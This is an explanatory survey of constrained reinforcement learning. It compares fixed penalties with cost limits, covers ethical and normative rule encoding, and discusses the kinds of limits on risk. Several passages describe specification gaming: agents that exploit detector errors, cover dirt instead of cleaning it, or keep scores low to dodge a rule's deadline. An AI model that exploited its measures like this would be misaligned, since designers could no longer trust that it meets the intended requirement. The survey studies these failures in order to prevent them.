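The argument does not apply when the limit is above zero, because the best feasible policy may then break the rule occasionally and incur the penalty too, as in the two-action problem. A total ban avoids this difficulty because it is equivalent to removing every action that risks a breach, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

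The number of policies also matters. The vehicle that earned $\sqrt{v}$ at speed $v$, with a cost of $v$, could choose from infinitely many speeds. A total ban on that cost would require it to stand still. Its ratio of reward to cost is $\sqrt{v}/v = 1/\sqrt{v}$, which grows without bound as the speed approaches zero. The best speed under a weight $w$ is $1/(4w^2)$, so a large weight brings the vehicle close to a stop, but no finite weight enforces the ban exactly.

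Some bans are impossible to obey with certainty. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case limit, the best policy breaks the limit with probability zero as the penalty grows without bound, provided the policy's value stays finite. If no policy can comply, every policy's value falls to minus infinity, and the penalty no longer separates better policies from worse ones. *ROSARL* (2023) instead aims to make unsafe states as unlikely as possible. It derives a sufficient penalty from the environment's "controllability" and "diameter", roughly how much influence the agent has over events and how long it takes to get from place to place. Since these are seldom known, the agent estimates the penalty during training. In simulated control tasks, its agents learned to complete the task while avoiding unsafe states, whereas earlier methods often broke their limits.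 The approach suits only designers who want safety to take strict priority, because it allows no trade between a small unavoidable risk and a large gain in performance.

### The price of a rare breach

A finite weight can still be very large. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point per episode and breaks the rule once in 1,000 episodes, with a cost of 1 per breach. Its expected cost is 0.001 per episode, so the ratio of extra reward to expected cost is 1/0.001 = 1,000. At any weight below 1,000, the agent does best by taking the shortcut.

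If the designer sets the weight at 2,000, the short cut gains 1 point and loses an average of 2 to the penalty, so the agent should avoid it. But the agent may have trouble learning this, because it loses the 2,000 points in only 1 episode in 1,000. In the rest, the short cut earns an extra point, and there is a 61% chance that the agent sees no breach in its first 500 attempts. The penalty has a standard deviation of about 63 points per episode, so the agent needs about 16,000 attempts to reduce the standard error of the average penalty to half a point.

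Stating the rule as a limit of zero does not remove this problem. The multiplier also has to exceed 1,000 before the agent stops taking the shortcut, and it rises only when training happens to produce a breach. Allowing a small number of breaches, such as one in 2,000 episodes, would be a different requirement, and a fixed weight could then fail for the same reasons as with any other limit above zero.

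### Safe control and ethical rewards

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a version of the finite-penalty result for control systems in which some states, such as a crash, count as failures. They assume that the system is deterministic, that it starts where failure is still avoidable, and that failure follows within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. Then, for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure and performs as well as any safe controller can.

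The required penalty depends heavily on the discount factor. A car on ice may be certain to crash well before it hits anything. If the crash comes 20 steps after the last chance to avoid it, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about an eighth of its full size at the time of that decision, and a factor of 0.6 shrinks it to less than one part in 27,000. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

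Other terms in the reward can also raise the threshold, as their calculations for a simplified satellite show. The satellite fires a thruster to control its distance from a planet, and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it earned 1 point at a stable target position and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 point for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could still collect points after failure had become unavoidable. A reward that instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of at least 136, because some safe states then scored lower than states where failure was unavoidable.

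These calculations were possible because the satellite model was small enough to solve exactly. Massiani and colleagues do not settle whether the guarantee holds when a neural network represents the controller, and they warn that very large penalties can hinder exploration. They expect the result to extend to systems with random disturbances if some controller can avoid failure under every disturbance. If no controller can, they expect large penalties to hurt performance and recommend a limit on risk instead.

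Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) prove a similar theorem for machine ethics in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. They give an agent one reward for its own task, a penalty for breaking moral norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the best possible score on both moral measures at once. They prove that if such a policy exists and the problem is finite, some finite weight on the moral rewards makes every optimal policy ethical. As in the largest-ratio argument, the proof raises the weight until no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. The condition is slightly more general than a total ban, because the best possible score may still include some breaches.

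Their example is a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, where it earns 20. Throwing the rubbish at another agent brings a moral penalty of 10, and putting it in a bin earns a moral bonus of 10. The table gives the discounted returns of the three policies that are optimal at some weight.

| Policy | Own reward | Norms | Praise | Weights at which it is best |
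|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Throw it elsewhere | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The last threshold is the reward the agent gives up by using the bin, divided by the moral bonus it gains: (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. Training with a weight above 0.7 produced an agent that used the bin. To find this threshold, the method first computes the policies that are optimal at different weights, picks out the ethical ones and solves for the weight at which they outscore the others. The designer therefore has to solve the problem with several objectives before training on a single reward. This can be impractical for larger problems. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version for several agents as suitable only for small problems, and extend it with deep reinforcement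 learning, which uses neural networks. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) recounts that other papers in the series rank several moral values in strict order.

The weight needed also depends on which states the agent might start in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to an agent with duties not to push people and to rescue anyone who falls into the water. A weight of 0.53 was enough if every episode began in the usual starting state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every possible state required 3.56. An agent trained with the lower weight could therefore behave badly after an unusual start, even if it behaved well in all its usual episodes.

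### Penalising only the excess

All these penalties charge the agent for every breach. A penalty can also apply only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit, and it can then enforce limits above zero. In the two-action problem, where the agent takes the risk with probability $p$ and the limit is 0.2, the total becomes

$$0.4 + 0.6p - \rho\,\max(0,\ p - 0.2)$$

For any $\rho$ above 0.6, the correct multiplier from before, this rises until $p = 0.2$ and falls afterwards, so the best feasible policy is the only optimal one. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) reports the same condition for an earlier penalty method, which is equivalent to the constrained problem if its penalty factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier.

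The sharp corner at 0.2 is essential. With a smooth penalty of $\rho\,(p-0.2)^2$ above the limit, the best probability of taking the risk is $0.2 + 0.3/\rho$, which is 30% at $\rho = 3$ and 21% at $\rho = 30$. The agent therefore exceeds the limit at any finite $\rho$. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as their weight grows to infinity, while certain penalties with corners can match it at a finite weight if further conditions hold. It adds that large weights make training noisier and can leave agents too cautious.

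These methods are also more complicated than an ordinary penalty. Whether a risky action is penalized depends on how often the agent takes the risk overall, so the designer cannot write the penalty as a fixed number of points per step. Training has to keep estimating the average cost, as it does when it updates a multiplier.

### The dispute in deep learning

Designers face the same choice outside reinforcement learning, for instance when a neural network must fit into a phone's memory or treat groups of people equally. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for such non-negotiable requirements. But they count penalties that apply only to the amount by which a limit is exceeded as proper constrained methods.

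Part of Ramirez and colleagues' argument is that a suitable weight may not exist, because the right answer may lie in a dent in the front, like the cautious action in the three-action problem. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ within a limit, and no weight gives the right answer for any limit between 0 and 1. Designers cannot easily check for such dents in advance, because they would have to solve the constrained problem first. The simplest way of adjusting a multiplier also fails to converge on this example. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates, but the method then found the right answer at every limit they tested.

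Even where suitable weights exist, finding them can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeat an earlier experiment in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. They repeatedly halved the interval between a weight that was too high and one that was too low, and needed seven full training runs to find a suitable one. A constrained method can meet the requirement in one run. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The researchers then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

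The comparison somewhat overstates the multiplier's advantage because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer search between the neighbouring weights 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good one. With a single rule, the multiplier is likely to save a handful of training runs. That saving matters more when a run takes weeks or when several weights have to be tuned together. The constrained runs took about 5% longer in the classification test and under 2% longer in the sparsity test.

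*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods, which adjust multipliers during training, are sensitive to the rate of adjustment. The multiplier swung back and forth, which disturbed learning, and higher rates could reduce performance dramatically. The paper recommends updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. So a designer who replaces weights with limits still has to tune this rate. A badly chosen rate may spoil the training, but it doesn't change the requirement.

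Ramirez and colleagues address several such objections. They agree that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that meeting a limit on training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties have the same problem with new data and move the difficulty of training to choosing the weights. They also grant that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline, but they distinguish an acceptable trade-off from compliance.

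Their remaining argument concerns accountability. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses, but whose fixed penalty lets it produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. A large enough weight would prevent this in a finite problem where perfect compliance is possible, so a penalty can express a ban in such a problem, but the example shows how easily someone could relax it. With the rare-breach short cut, lowering the weight from 1,500 to 800 would make breaking the rule worthwhile, yet the change would look like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from zero openly changes the requirement. A team that trains with penalties can get much of the same protection by writing down the permitted number of breaches and testing the finished agent against it.

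## Writing a rule as a cost and a limit

A groundskeeper who says "stay off the grass 99% of the time" has named an event and how often it may happen. To turn this into a constraint, the designer writes code that detects the event and sets a limit on its expected total. This is nearly mechanical when the event is easy to detect, but gets harder when a rule depends on the past or conflicts with another rule.

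### Counting events

Roy and colleagues use only indicator costs, which are 1 at each step where a named event occurs and 0 at every other step. The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected total of an indicator cost is

$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{event at step } t)$$

Dividing by the combined weight of all the steps, $Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$, turns this sum into a weighted average of probabilities:

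$$\frac{J_C(\pi)}{Z} = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(\text{event at step } t)}{\sum_t \gamma^t}$$

Without discounting, every step has the same weight, so the result is the share of time the event takes up. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight. The rule "off the grass 99% of the time" becomes $J_C(\pi)/Z \le 0.01$.

For trips of 70 one-second steps, $Z$ is 70 without discounting, so the robot may spend an average of 0.7 seconds per trip on the grass. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Z$ is about 50.5 and the limit on the discounted total is about 0.505. Designers can skip this conversion by setting the normalised limit of 0.01 directly. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the indicator over a batch of recorded steps, weighting each step equally, and compare the result with the limit. The requirement "look at the marker 90% of the time" can be written by reversing the indicator, so that each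 step spent looking elsewhere has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1.

A share of steps is a poor measure of rare, final events. If every 1,000-step episode ended in a crash, crashes would take up only 0.1% of the steps. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) ends the episode at the first safety breach, so the cost adds up to at most 1. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, discounted by how late the failure comes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 would allow 2.7% of episodes to fail at that point. The limit also applies to an average over episodes, which is weaker than a limit on each one.

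### Costs in arbitrary units

Some costs have no obvious scale, such as the sum of squared forces in a robot's joints. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers had to train an agent without constraints to see what range the costs fell in before choosing the limits. This takes an extra training run and bases the limit on what an unconstrained agent happens to do, which may have little to do with what is acceptable. The normalised limit on an indicator cost is always between 0 and 1, and its meaning is clear before any training.

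However, indicators don't measure severity. If a vehicle may exceed the speed limit 1% of the time, driving 50 km/h too fast uses up the allowance at the same rate as driving 1 km/h too fast. The designer can add another indicator, with a much stricter limit, for serious speeding, or use a graded cost in a familiar unit, such as km/h above the speed limit.

### What happens once the rule is met

Under a fixed penalty, each second on the grass that the robot avoids is worth the same number of points, whether it spends 30 seconds there or 1. Under a limit, there is no reason to reduce the cost further once the robot complies. Roy and colleagues call this saturation and credit the idea to *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). In terms of multipliers, the best feasible policy satisfies

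$$\lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big) = 0$$

for every cost $k$. Either the cost is exactly at its limit or its weight is zero.

Saturation prevents some needless caution. Suppose the groundskeeper tolerates an average of 12 seconds on the grass per trip. With a penalty weight of 2, the robot keeps to the path, earns 30 points and uses none of the 12 seconds. With a limit of 12 seconds, it does best to cut the bend on 90% of trips and drive straight across the lawn on the other 10%, which earns an average of 46.5 points. However, the groundskeeper may not expect the trips straight across the lawn.

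In general, when a single limit reduces the reward the agent can earn, the best feasible policy uses the whole allowance. Suppose a feasible policy leaves some of its allowance unused, and another policy earns more but breaks the limit. The agent could follow the second policy on a small share of trips, earning more while still complying, so the first policy wasn't the best feasible one.

A designer who wants the agent to leave some of the allowance unused can set a lower limit or add a small penalty. With a limit of 12 seconds and a penalty of 1 point per second, driving across the lawn and keeping to the path each total 30 points, while cutting the bend totals 35, so the robot cuts the bend on every trip.

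### Rules about the past

Suppose the robot must clean its wheels after touching the grass and before reaching the door. Its position at the door doesn't show whether it has broken this rule. The designer can add a memory variable to the state that changes to "dirty" when the robot touches grass and back to "clean" when it washes its wheels. The designer can then assign an indicator cost to reaching the door while the variable is "dirty", as with any other event.

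Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, do this systematically by writing the conditions for breaking each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and detects the breach. The agent learns from the states of the automata together with its own. Each added rule can multiply the number of combined states, so ten rules with three-state automata can increase it by a factor of up to 59,049.

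### Rules that apply only sometimes

Rewarding compliance can make an agent prolong its episodes, and this approach works especially badly for conditional rules. For example, an agent that is nowhere near a tree already complies with "do not cut wood from trees", so it collects the reward.

Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a travelling merchant who earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item unloaded at the market. The merchant also earns $r$ points for every step on which it isn't breaking a ban on cutting wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, $r$ must be above 103 for the merchant to do better by obeying the ban than by breaking it. But $r$ must also be below 60, or the merchant does better to stay among bandits and collect $r$ until its injuries end the episode, so no value of $r$ works. Penalising breaches avoids this problem because an agent gains nothing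 while the rule doesn't apply. An indicator cost for breaches has the same advantage.

The limit on a conditional rule also needs care. If a vehicle meets a red light on 2% of its steps, a limit of 0.01 on running red lights lets it run half of them. To make it stop at 99% of red lights, the designer can rearrange the requirement:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{runs a red light})}{\Pr(\text{meets a red light})} \le 0.01 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{runs a red light}) - 0.01\,\Pr(\text{meets a red light}) \le 0$$

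A rule that a vehicle may run at most 1% of the red lights it meets can be written as a standard constraint with a limit of zero. The cost is 0.99 when the vehicle runs a red light and −0.01 when it stops at one. However, because each stop earns a small credit, the vehicle could in principle take a detour and stop at 99 extra red lights to offset running one.

### Duties that follow a breach

The rule about cleaning wheels applies only after the robot has broken the rule about grass. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that should keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, should order more medicine. According to *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a theory that separates only ideal from non-ideal situations can't express such duties. A half-empty cabinet is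 non-ideal whether or not the agent has ordered more medicine, but ordering it is better.

A single cost for breaking any rule has the same defect. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover to check each action against a set of rules and gave every forbidden action the same penalty. In a small version of Pac-Man, a ban on eating ghosts reduced the number eaten from 0.85 to 0.14 per game. But Neufeld points out that if an agent fails in its main duty, this method penalises the fallback action just as much as doing nothing useful.

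Separate costs solve the problem. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) required the merchant to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, to hand over its goods. When they forced it through one dangerous area, it handed over its goods and then avoided the next dangerous area.

### Rules that conflict

Sometimes a designer can resolve a conflict between rules in advance. A longer version of Neufeld's 2022 paper describes a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. If the cost counts only speeding without an emergency, the rule against speeding no longer conflicts with the rule to save the child.

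If a conflict remains, there may be no feasible policy, and ordinary multiplier training can fail badly. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible rule after 7.5 million of 10 million training steps. While the impossible rule was in force, the multiplier kept growing, the agent's estimates of future returns diverged, and its performance collapsed. Keeping the multipliers within a fixed range prevented the collapse, although the original rule remained impossible to satisfy.

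Designers can instead rank the rules. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues required the merchant to reach the market before sunset and ranked this duty above the ban on dangerous areas. With the ban alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both rules, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of another, although the route through it had more resources. The weights that enforced this ranking were 15.5 for the sunset rule and 57.5 for the danger rule, so anyone who inferred the ranking from the weights would get it backwards. Computing the weights took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even on this small map.

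A strict ranking can also produce useless behaviour. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. A limit that allowed a small risk of collision would let it drive. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead relax the ranking, so that a large improvement on a minor rule can outweigh a slight setback on a major one, and search for penalty weights that score well under the relaxed ranking.

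They tested this on a larger version of Pac-Man with two ghosts. One rule bans eating ghosts, but a higher-ranking rule requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100. Another rule requires it to skip a turn after eating a ghost. The table shows the average results per game for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm.

| Rules in training | Failures to eat a ghost in time | Ghosts eaten | Failures to give up a turn | Game score |
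|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| Eat one in time, otherwise none | 0.04 | 1.03 | – | 909 |
| The same, and give up a turn after eating | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 1,030 |

The agents with conflicting rules ate about one ghost per game, the smallest number that satisfies the higher-ranking rule. This shows that indicator events can express conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations in a fairly complex game. These agents had fixed penalties, though, so the result doesn't show that constrained training would work as well. The search covered 100 combinations of weights for each set of rules, with five agents trained for each combination. For the hardest sets, each agent took about five hours to train, or about 2,500 hours per set on one processor core.

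### Which requirements should be limits?

A designer doesn't have to turn every requirement into a limit. Berducci and Grosu note that a realistic driving task can have over 200 requirements. They sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, in decreasing order of importance. Their example is a cart that balances a pole and has to pass under a hanging obstacle. For safety, the pole must never fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. The target is to reach a given place. For comfort, the pole should stay nearly upright as often as possible, but the cart has to tilt it to get past the obstacle.

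A small formal language from *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) expresses these requirements, using words such as "ensure" for safety and "encourage" for comfort. Each safety requirement becomes an indicator cost with its own limit, and reaching the target earns the reward. Comfort requirements are included only through potential-based shaping.

This division keeps the agent from trading safety for speed or comfort beyond the limits. But since this kind of shaping can't change which policy is best, a smooth ride and a jerky one rank equally if both reach the target equally fast. Shaping may still affect which policy an imperfect training run finds. A designer who wants a smooth ride would need to add a small penalty or a separate limit.

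### When the cost measures the wrong thing

The main objection to limits is that they only move the designer's error from the weight, where it gives the wrong trade-off, to the cost. If the cost is badly chosen, an agent can satisfy the letter of a rule and still do what the designer wanted to prevent.

The objection rests on the fact that a detector seldom records harm itself, only something related to it. The robot's camera, for example, detects green pixels, while the groundskeeper cares about damage to the lawn. Even random errors can matter. If a detector misses half of all breaches, a limit of 1% allows a true rate of 2%. If it raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless steps, no policy can meet the 1% limit. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume that their software labels events correctly, and warn that errors would cause missed or unwarranted penalties.

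The next premise is that the agent will learn to exploit these errors. If the camera mistakes shaded grass for path, the robot has no reason to avoid the shade and may cross the lawn only there. The detector may have missed very little grass when the designer tested it on randomly chosen photographs, but the trained robot seeks out the places where the detector fails. This premise holds only if the agent can reach situations where the error occurs and exploiting it increases reward.

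Agents can exploit the wording of a rule in the same way. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also trained Pac-Man agents with a deep Q-network, using the weights they had chosen for PPO. With the two conflicting rules about ghosts, these agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. The deadline was 100 points, and any agent that reached it must have broken one of the two rules, so the agents never reached 100 points in at least half of the games. They won only 18% of their games. They may have learned badly, but their low scores also kept them from reaching the deadline.

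A limit on the share of time spent on the grass has a similar loophole. A robot that always cuts the bend spends 10 of its 55 seconds, or 18%, on the grass. It could meet a limit of 15% by waiting on the path for 12 seconds, even though it would still spend 10 seconds on the grass. Limiting the seconds on the grass per trip would close this loophole.

According to the objection, a designer has to foresee every loophole. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, a cleaning agent can raise its measured reward by covering dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it to the bin. Covering dirt takes one action, while proper cleaning requires the agent to find the dirt, pick it up, find the bin and drop it in, so the agent discovers the trick much more easily through random exploration. The proposed remedy is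 a cost of 1, multiplied by a fixed weight, for each step spent covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. These costs apply only to the two known tricks, so the agent would incur no cost for a new one.

This argument is persuasive that behaviour still has to be specified carefully when using limits. It's a weaker argument for fixed penalties, because a penalty uses the same detector and has the same loopholes.

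### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

If a rule is hard to write down, a designer may be able to infer it from people who already follow it. This is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that assumes the reward is known and alternates between two steps. One step trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to maximise the reward under the current constraint. The other looks for the cost that best separates this policy from the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

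$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\,\big[J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_E)\big]$$

Suppose human couriers always keep to the path. An unconstrained robot drives across the lawn, so the method marks the lawn as forbidden. The robot then tries another route. If the couriers avoid that route too, the method also marks it as forbidden, and the process repeats until the robot's behaviour is hard to tell from theirs.

The couriers' behaviour doesn't fully determine the rule. If they avoid an alley only because they dislike it, the method may forbid the alley. If a flower bed lies away from every quick route, neither the couriers nor the robot will go there, so nothing leads the method to mark it as forbidden. If the depot then moves, the robot could drive through the flowers.

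According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), a constraint learned from safe behaviour rules out both the states where failure has happened and the states from which it can no longer be avoided. The set of states from which failure is unavoidable is called a backward reachable tube. For example, a driver who never hits a wall also never approaches one too fast to stop, so the learned constraint covers both. This is useful for safety, but the boundary depends on the vehicle's brakes, so a constraint learned from a car would be too lax for a heavy lorry.

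Recent methods address some of these difficulties. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) deals with the lack of unsafe examples, which are often too dangerous to collect. SafeQIL, the algorithm Papadopoulos and Vouros present in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), tries to balance caution against reward by combining each action's expected reward with an estimate of how safe the state is. They report that it compares well with existing methods on benchmark tasks. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints as temporal logic formulas, which suit rules about the past and are readable by people.

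A learned constraint is still a proxy for the intended rule. Its errors come from the choice of demonstrations and the learning method. If the constraint is a neural network, these errors may be harder to find than a mistake in a written rule. The same is true for language models, where another trained model often determines which answers count as harmful.

### Checking a separate cost

Defenders of limits may reply that a separate cost can at least be inspected. A person can watch a sample of trips, count the seconds the robot spends on the grass and compare the count with its log. If the two disagree, the detector is wrong. If they agree but the lawn is still in poor condition, the designer has chosen the wrong event to measure. A single total that mixes delivery points with penalties would not show which mistake occurred.

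Teams that use fixed penalties can keep the same logs, but a constrained method cannot run without a separate cost and a stated limit.

The check should not rely on the detector used in training, because the agent may have learned to exploit its errors. The check also needs enough data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of trips involve a crash, a tester needs about 300 independent trips without a crash. A limit of one crash in 10,000 trips requires about 30,000.

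## Limits on average, per episode and at every step

Two robots with the same average number of collisions can spread them differently across episodes. Suppose each has ten collisions in 100 episodes. Robot A collides once in each of ten episodes, and robot B has all ten collisions in a single episode. Both average 0.1 collisions per episode, so both meet a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost. If the designer instead allows collisions in at most 5% of episodes, robot A fails with 10% and robot B passes with 1%. If the limit is one collision in any single episode, only robot A passes.

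### Five kinds of limit

Let $D$ be the total cost of one episode, here the number of collisions. The table lists the main kinds of limit and shows whether each robot meets them, assuming the 100 episodes are typical.

| Kind of limit | Condition | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[D] \le d$ | 0.1 collisions | 0.1 collisions |
| Probability of violation (with $d = 0$) | $\Pr(D > d) \le \delta$ | 10% of episodes | 1% of episodes |
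| Average of the worst cases (worst 5%) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(D) \le \beta$ | 1 collision | 2 collisions |
| Budget in every episode | $\Pr(D \le d) = 1$ | Needs a budget of 1 | Needs a budget of 10 |
| Condition in every state (no collision) | $\Pr(C(s_t,a_t) \le \xi \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | Broken | Broken |

A limit on expected cost gives only a weak guarantee about individual episodes. For example, if collisions average 0.1 per episode, at most 10% of episodes contain one, because collisions come in whole numbers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that such a limit doesn't directly express the requirement that each individual request stay within its budget.

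Engineers usually call a limit on the probability of violation a chance constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends it where failure is a clear-cut event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A chance constraint ignores how bad a violation is. Robot B's probability of violation would still be 1% if it collided a thousand times in its one bad episode.

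Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take account of this. It is the average cost over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of episodes, and Chow and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ D-\nu)\big] \Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the formula averages the worst five episodes in 100. Robot A has one collision in each of these, so its CVaR is 1. Robot B has ten collisions in one and none in the other four, so its CVaR is 2. The measure became popular in finance, where an unlikely loss can be ruinous. But because CVaR is also an average, it can be much lower than the number of collisions in the worst episode, as it is for robot B.

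A per-episode budget limits the total cost of every episode, not just the average across episodes. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies a budget that must also hold at every moment within the episode. The two versions differ only if costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station, where it would take on 20. Its net use would be 40 litres, within the budget, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

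A condition that must hold in every state applies to each step separately, like a speed limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note that the permitted value may vary over time, as speed limits do along a road. Such a condition doesn't restrict the total, so a vehicle may drive at exactly the speed limit all day.

### Replacing one limit with another

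Limits on probability are awkward to train with, because whether an episode contains a violation is a single yes-or-no fact about the whole episode. An expected cost can stand in for it. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr(\text{some step is unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A designer who accepts a violation in 5% of episodes can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.05. This limit can be much stricter than intended. If a robot that falls stays down for 50 steps, and each of them counts as unsafe, the limit allows a fall in only 0.1% of episodes.

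Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made this substitution when training a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory covers probability limits directly, but training on those limits directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. By their formula, setting a 5% limit on a 70-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees only a 7.2% limit. Designers can set a tighter limit to compensate.

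### Letting the agent see its budget

When every episode has its own budget, the right action depends on how much of that budget is left. Suppose the delivery robot may spend at most 10 seconds on the grass on any trip. Its route has two bends, and cutting either one saves 10 seconds. The first short cut takes 4 or 8 seconds on the grass, with equal probability, and the second always takes 5. If the robot tracks its time on the grass, it can always cut the first bend and cut the second only when the first took 4 seconds, which saves 15 seconds on average. If its actions depend only on its position, it must act the same way in both cases, so it has to give up one of the short cuts and saves only 10 seconds.

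McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. They also prove that the agent can use the total cost so far in place of its full history.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a wrapper that fits around almost any learning algorithm ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). It works as follows:

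1. At the start of an episode, a new variable $z$ is set to the budget, $z_0 = d$.
2. After each step, the wrapper subtracts the cost and rescales for discounting: $z_{t+1} = \big(z_t - C(s_t,a_t)\big)/\gamma$. Without discounting, this is plain subtraction.
3. The agent receives $z$ as part of its state.
4. While $z$ is zero or more, the agent earns its usual reward. Once $z$ is negative, it gets a large fixed penalty at every step instead.

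Costs are never negative here, so an agent that has exceeded its budget can't get back within it. Staying within the budget for the episode is therefore the same as never reaching a state where $z$ is below zero. The wrapper has turned the budget into a total ban on those states, which a large enough fixed penalty can enforce in a finite problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite total obeys the budget with probability 1. Real training needs a finite penalty, which only approximates this.

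Their experiments show why the stricter guarantee can matter. In one task, an agent had to balance a double pendulum, and the safety cost was correlated with doing the task well. Two standard methods that limit the expected cost met their limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and letting them run high from others. Some episodes looked much like those of an agent with no limit. Sauté stayed within the budget and had the best overall performance. When the researchers hid $z$ from the agent but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. Hiding $z$ made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, because every episode began in nearly the same position and costs built up in a similar way.

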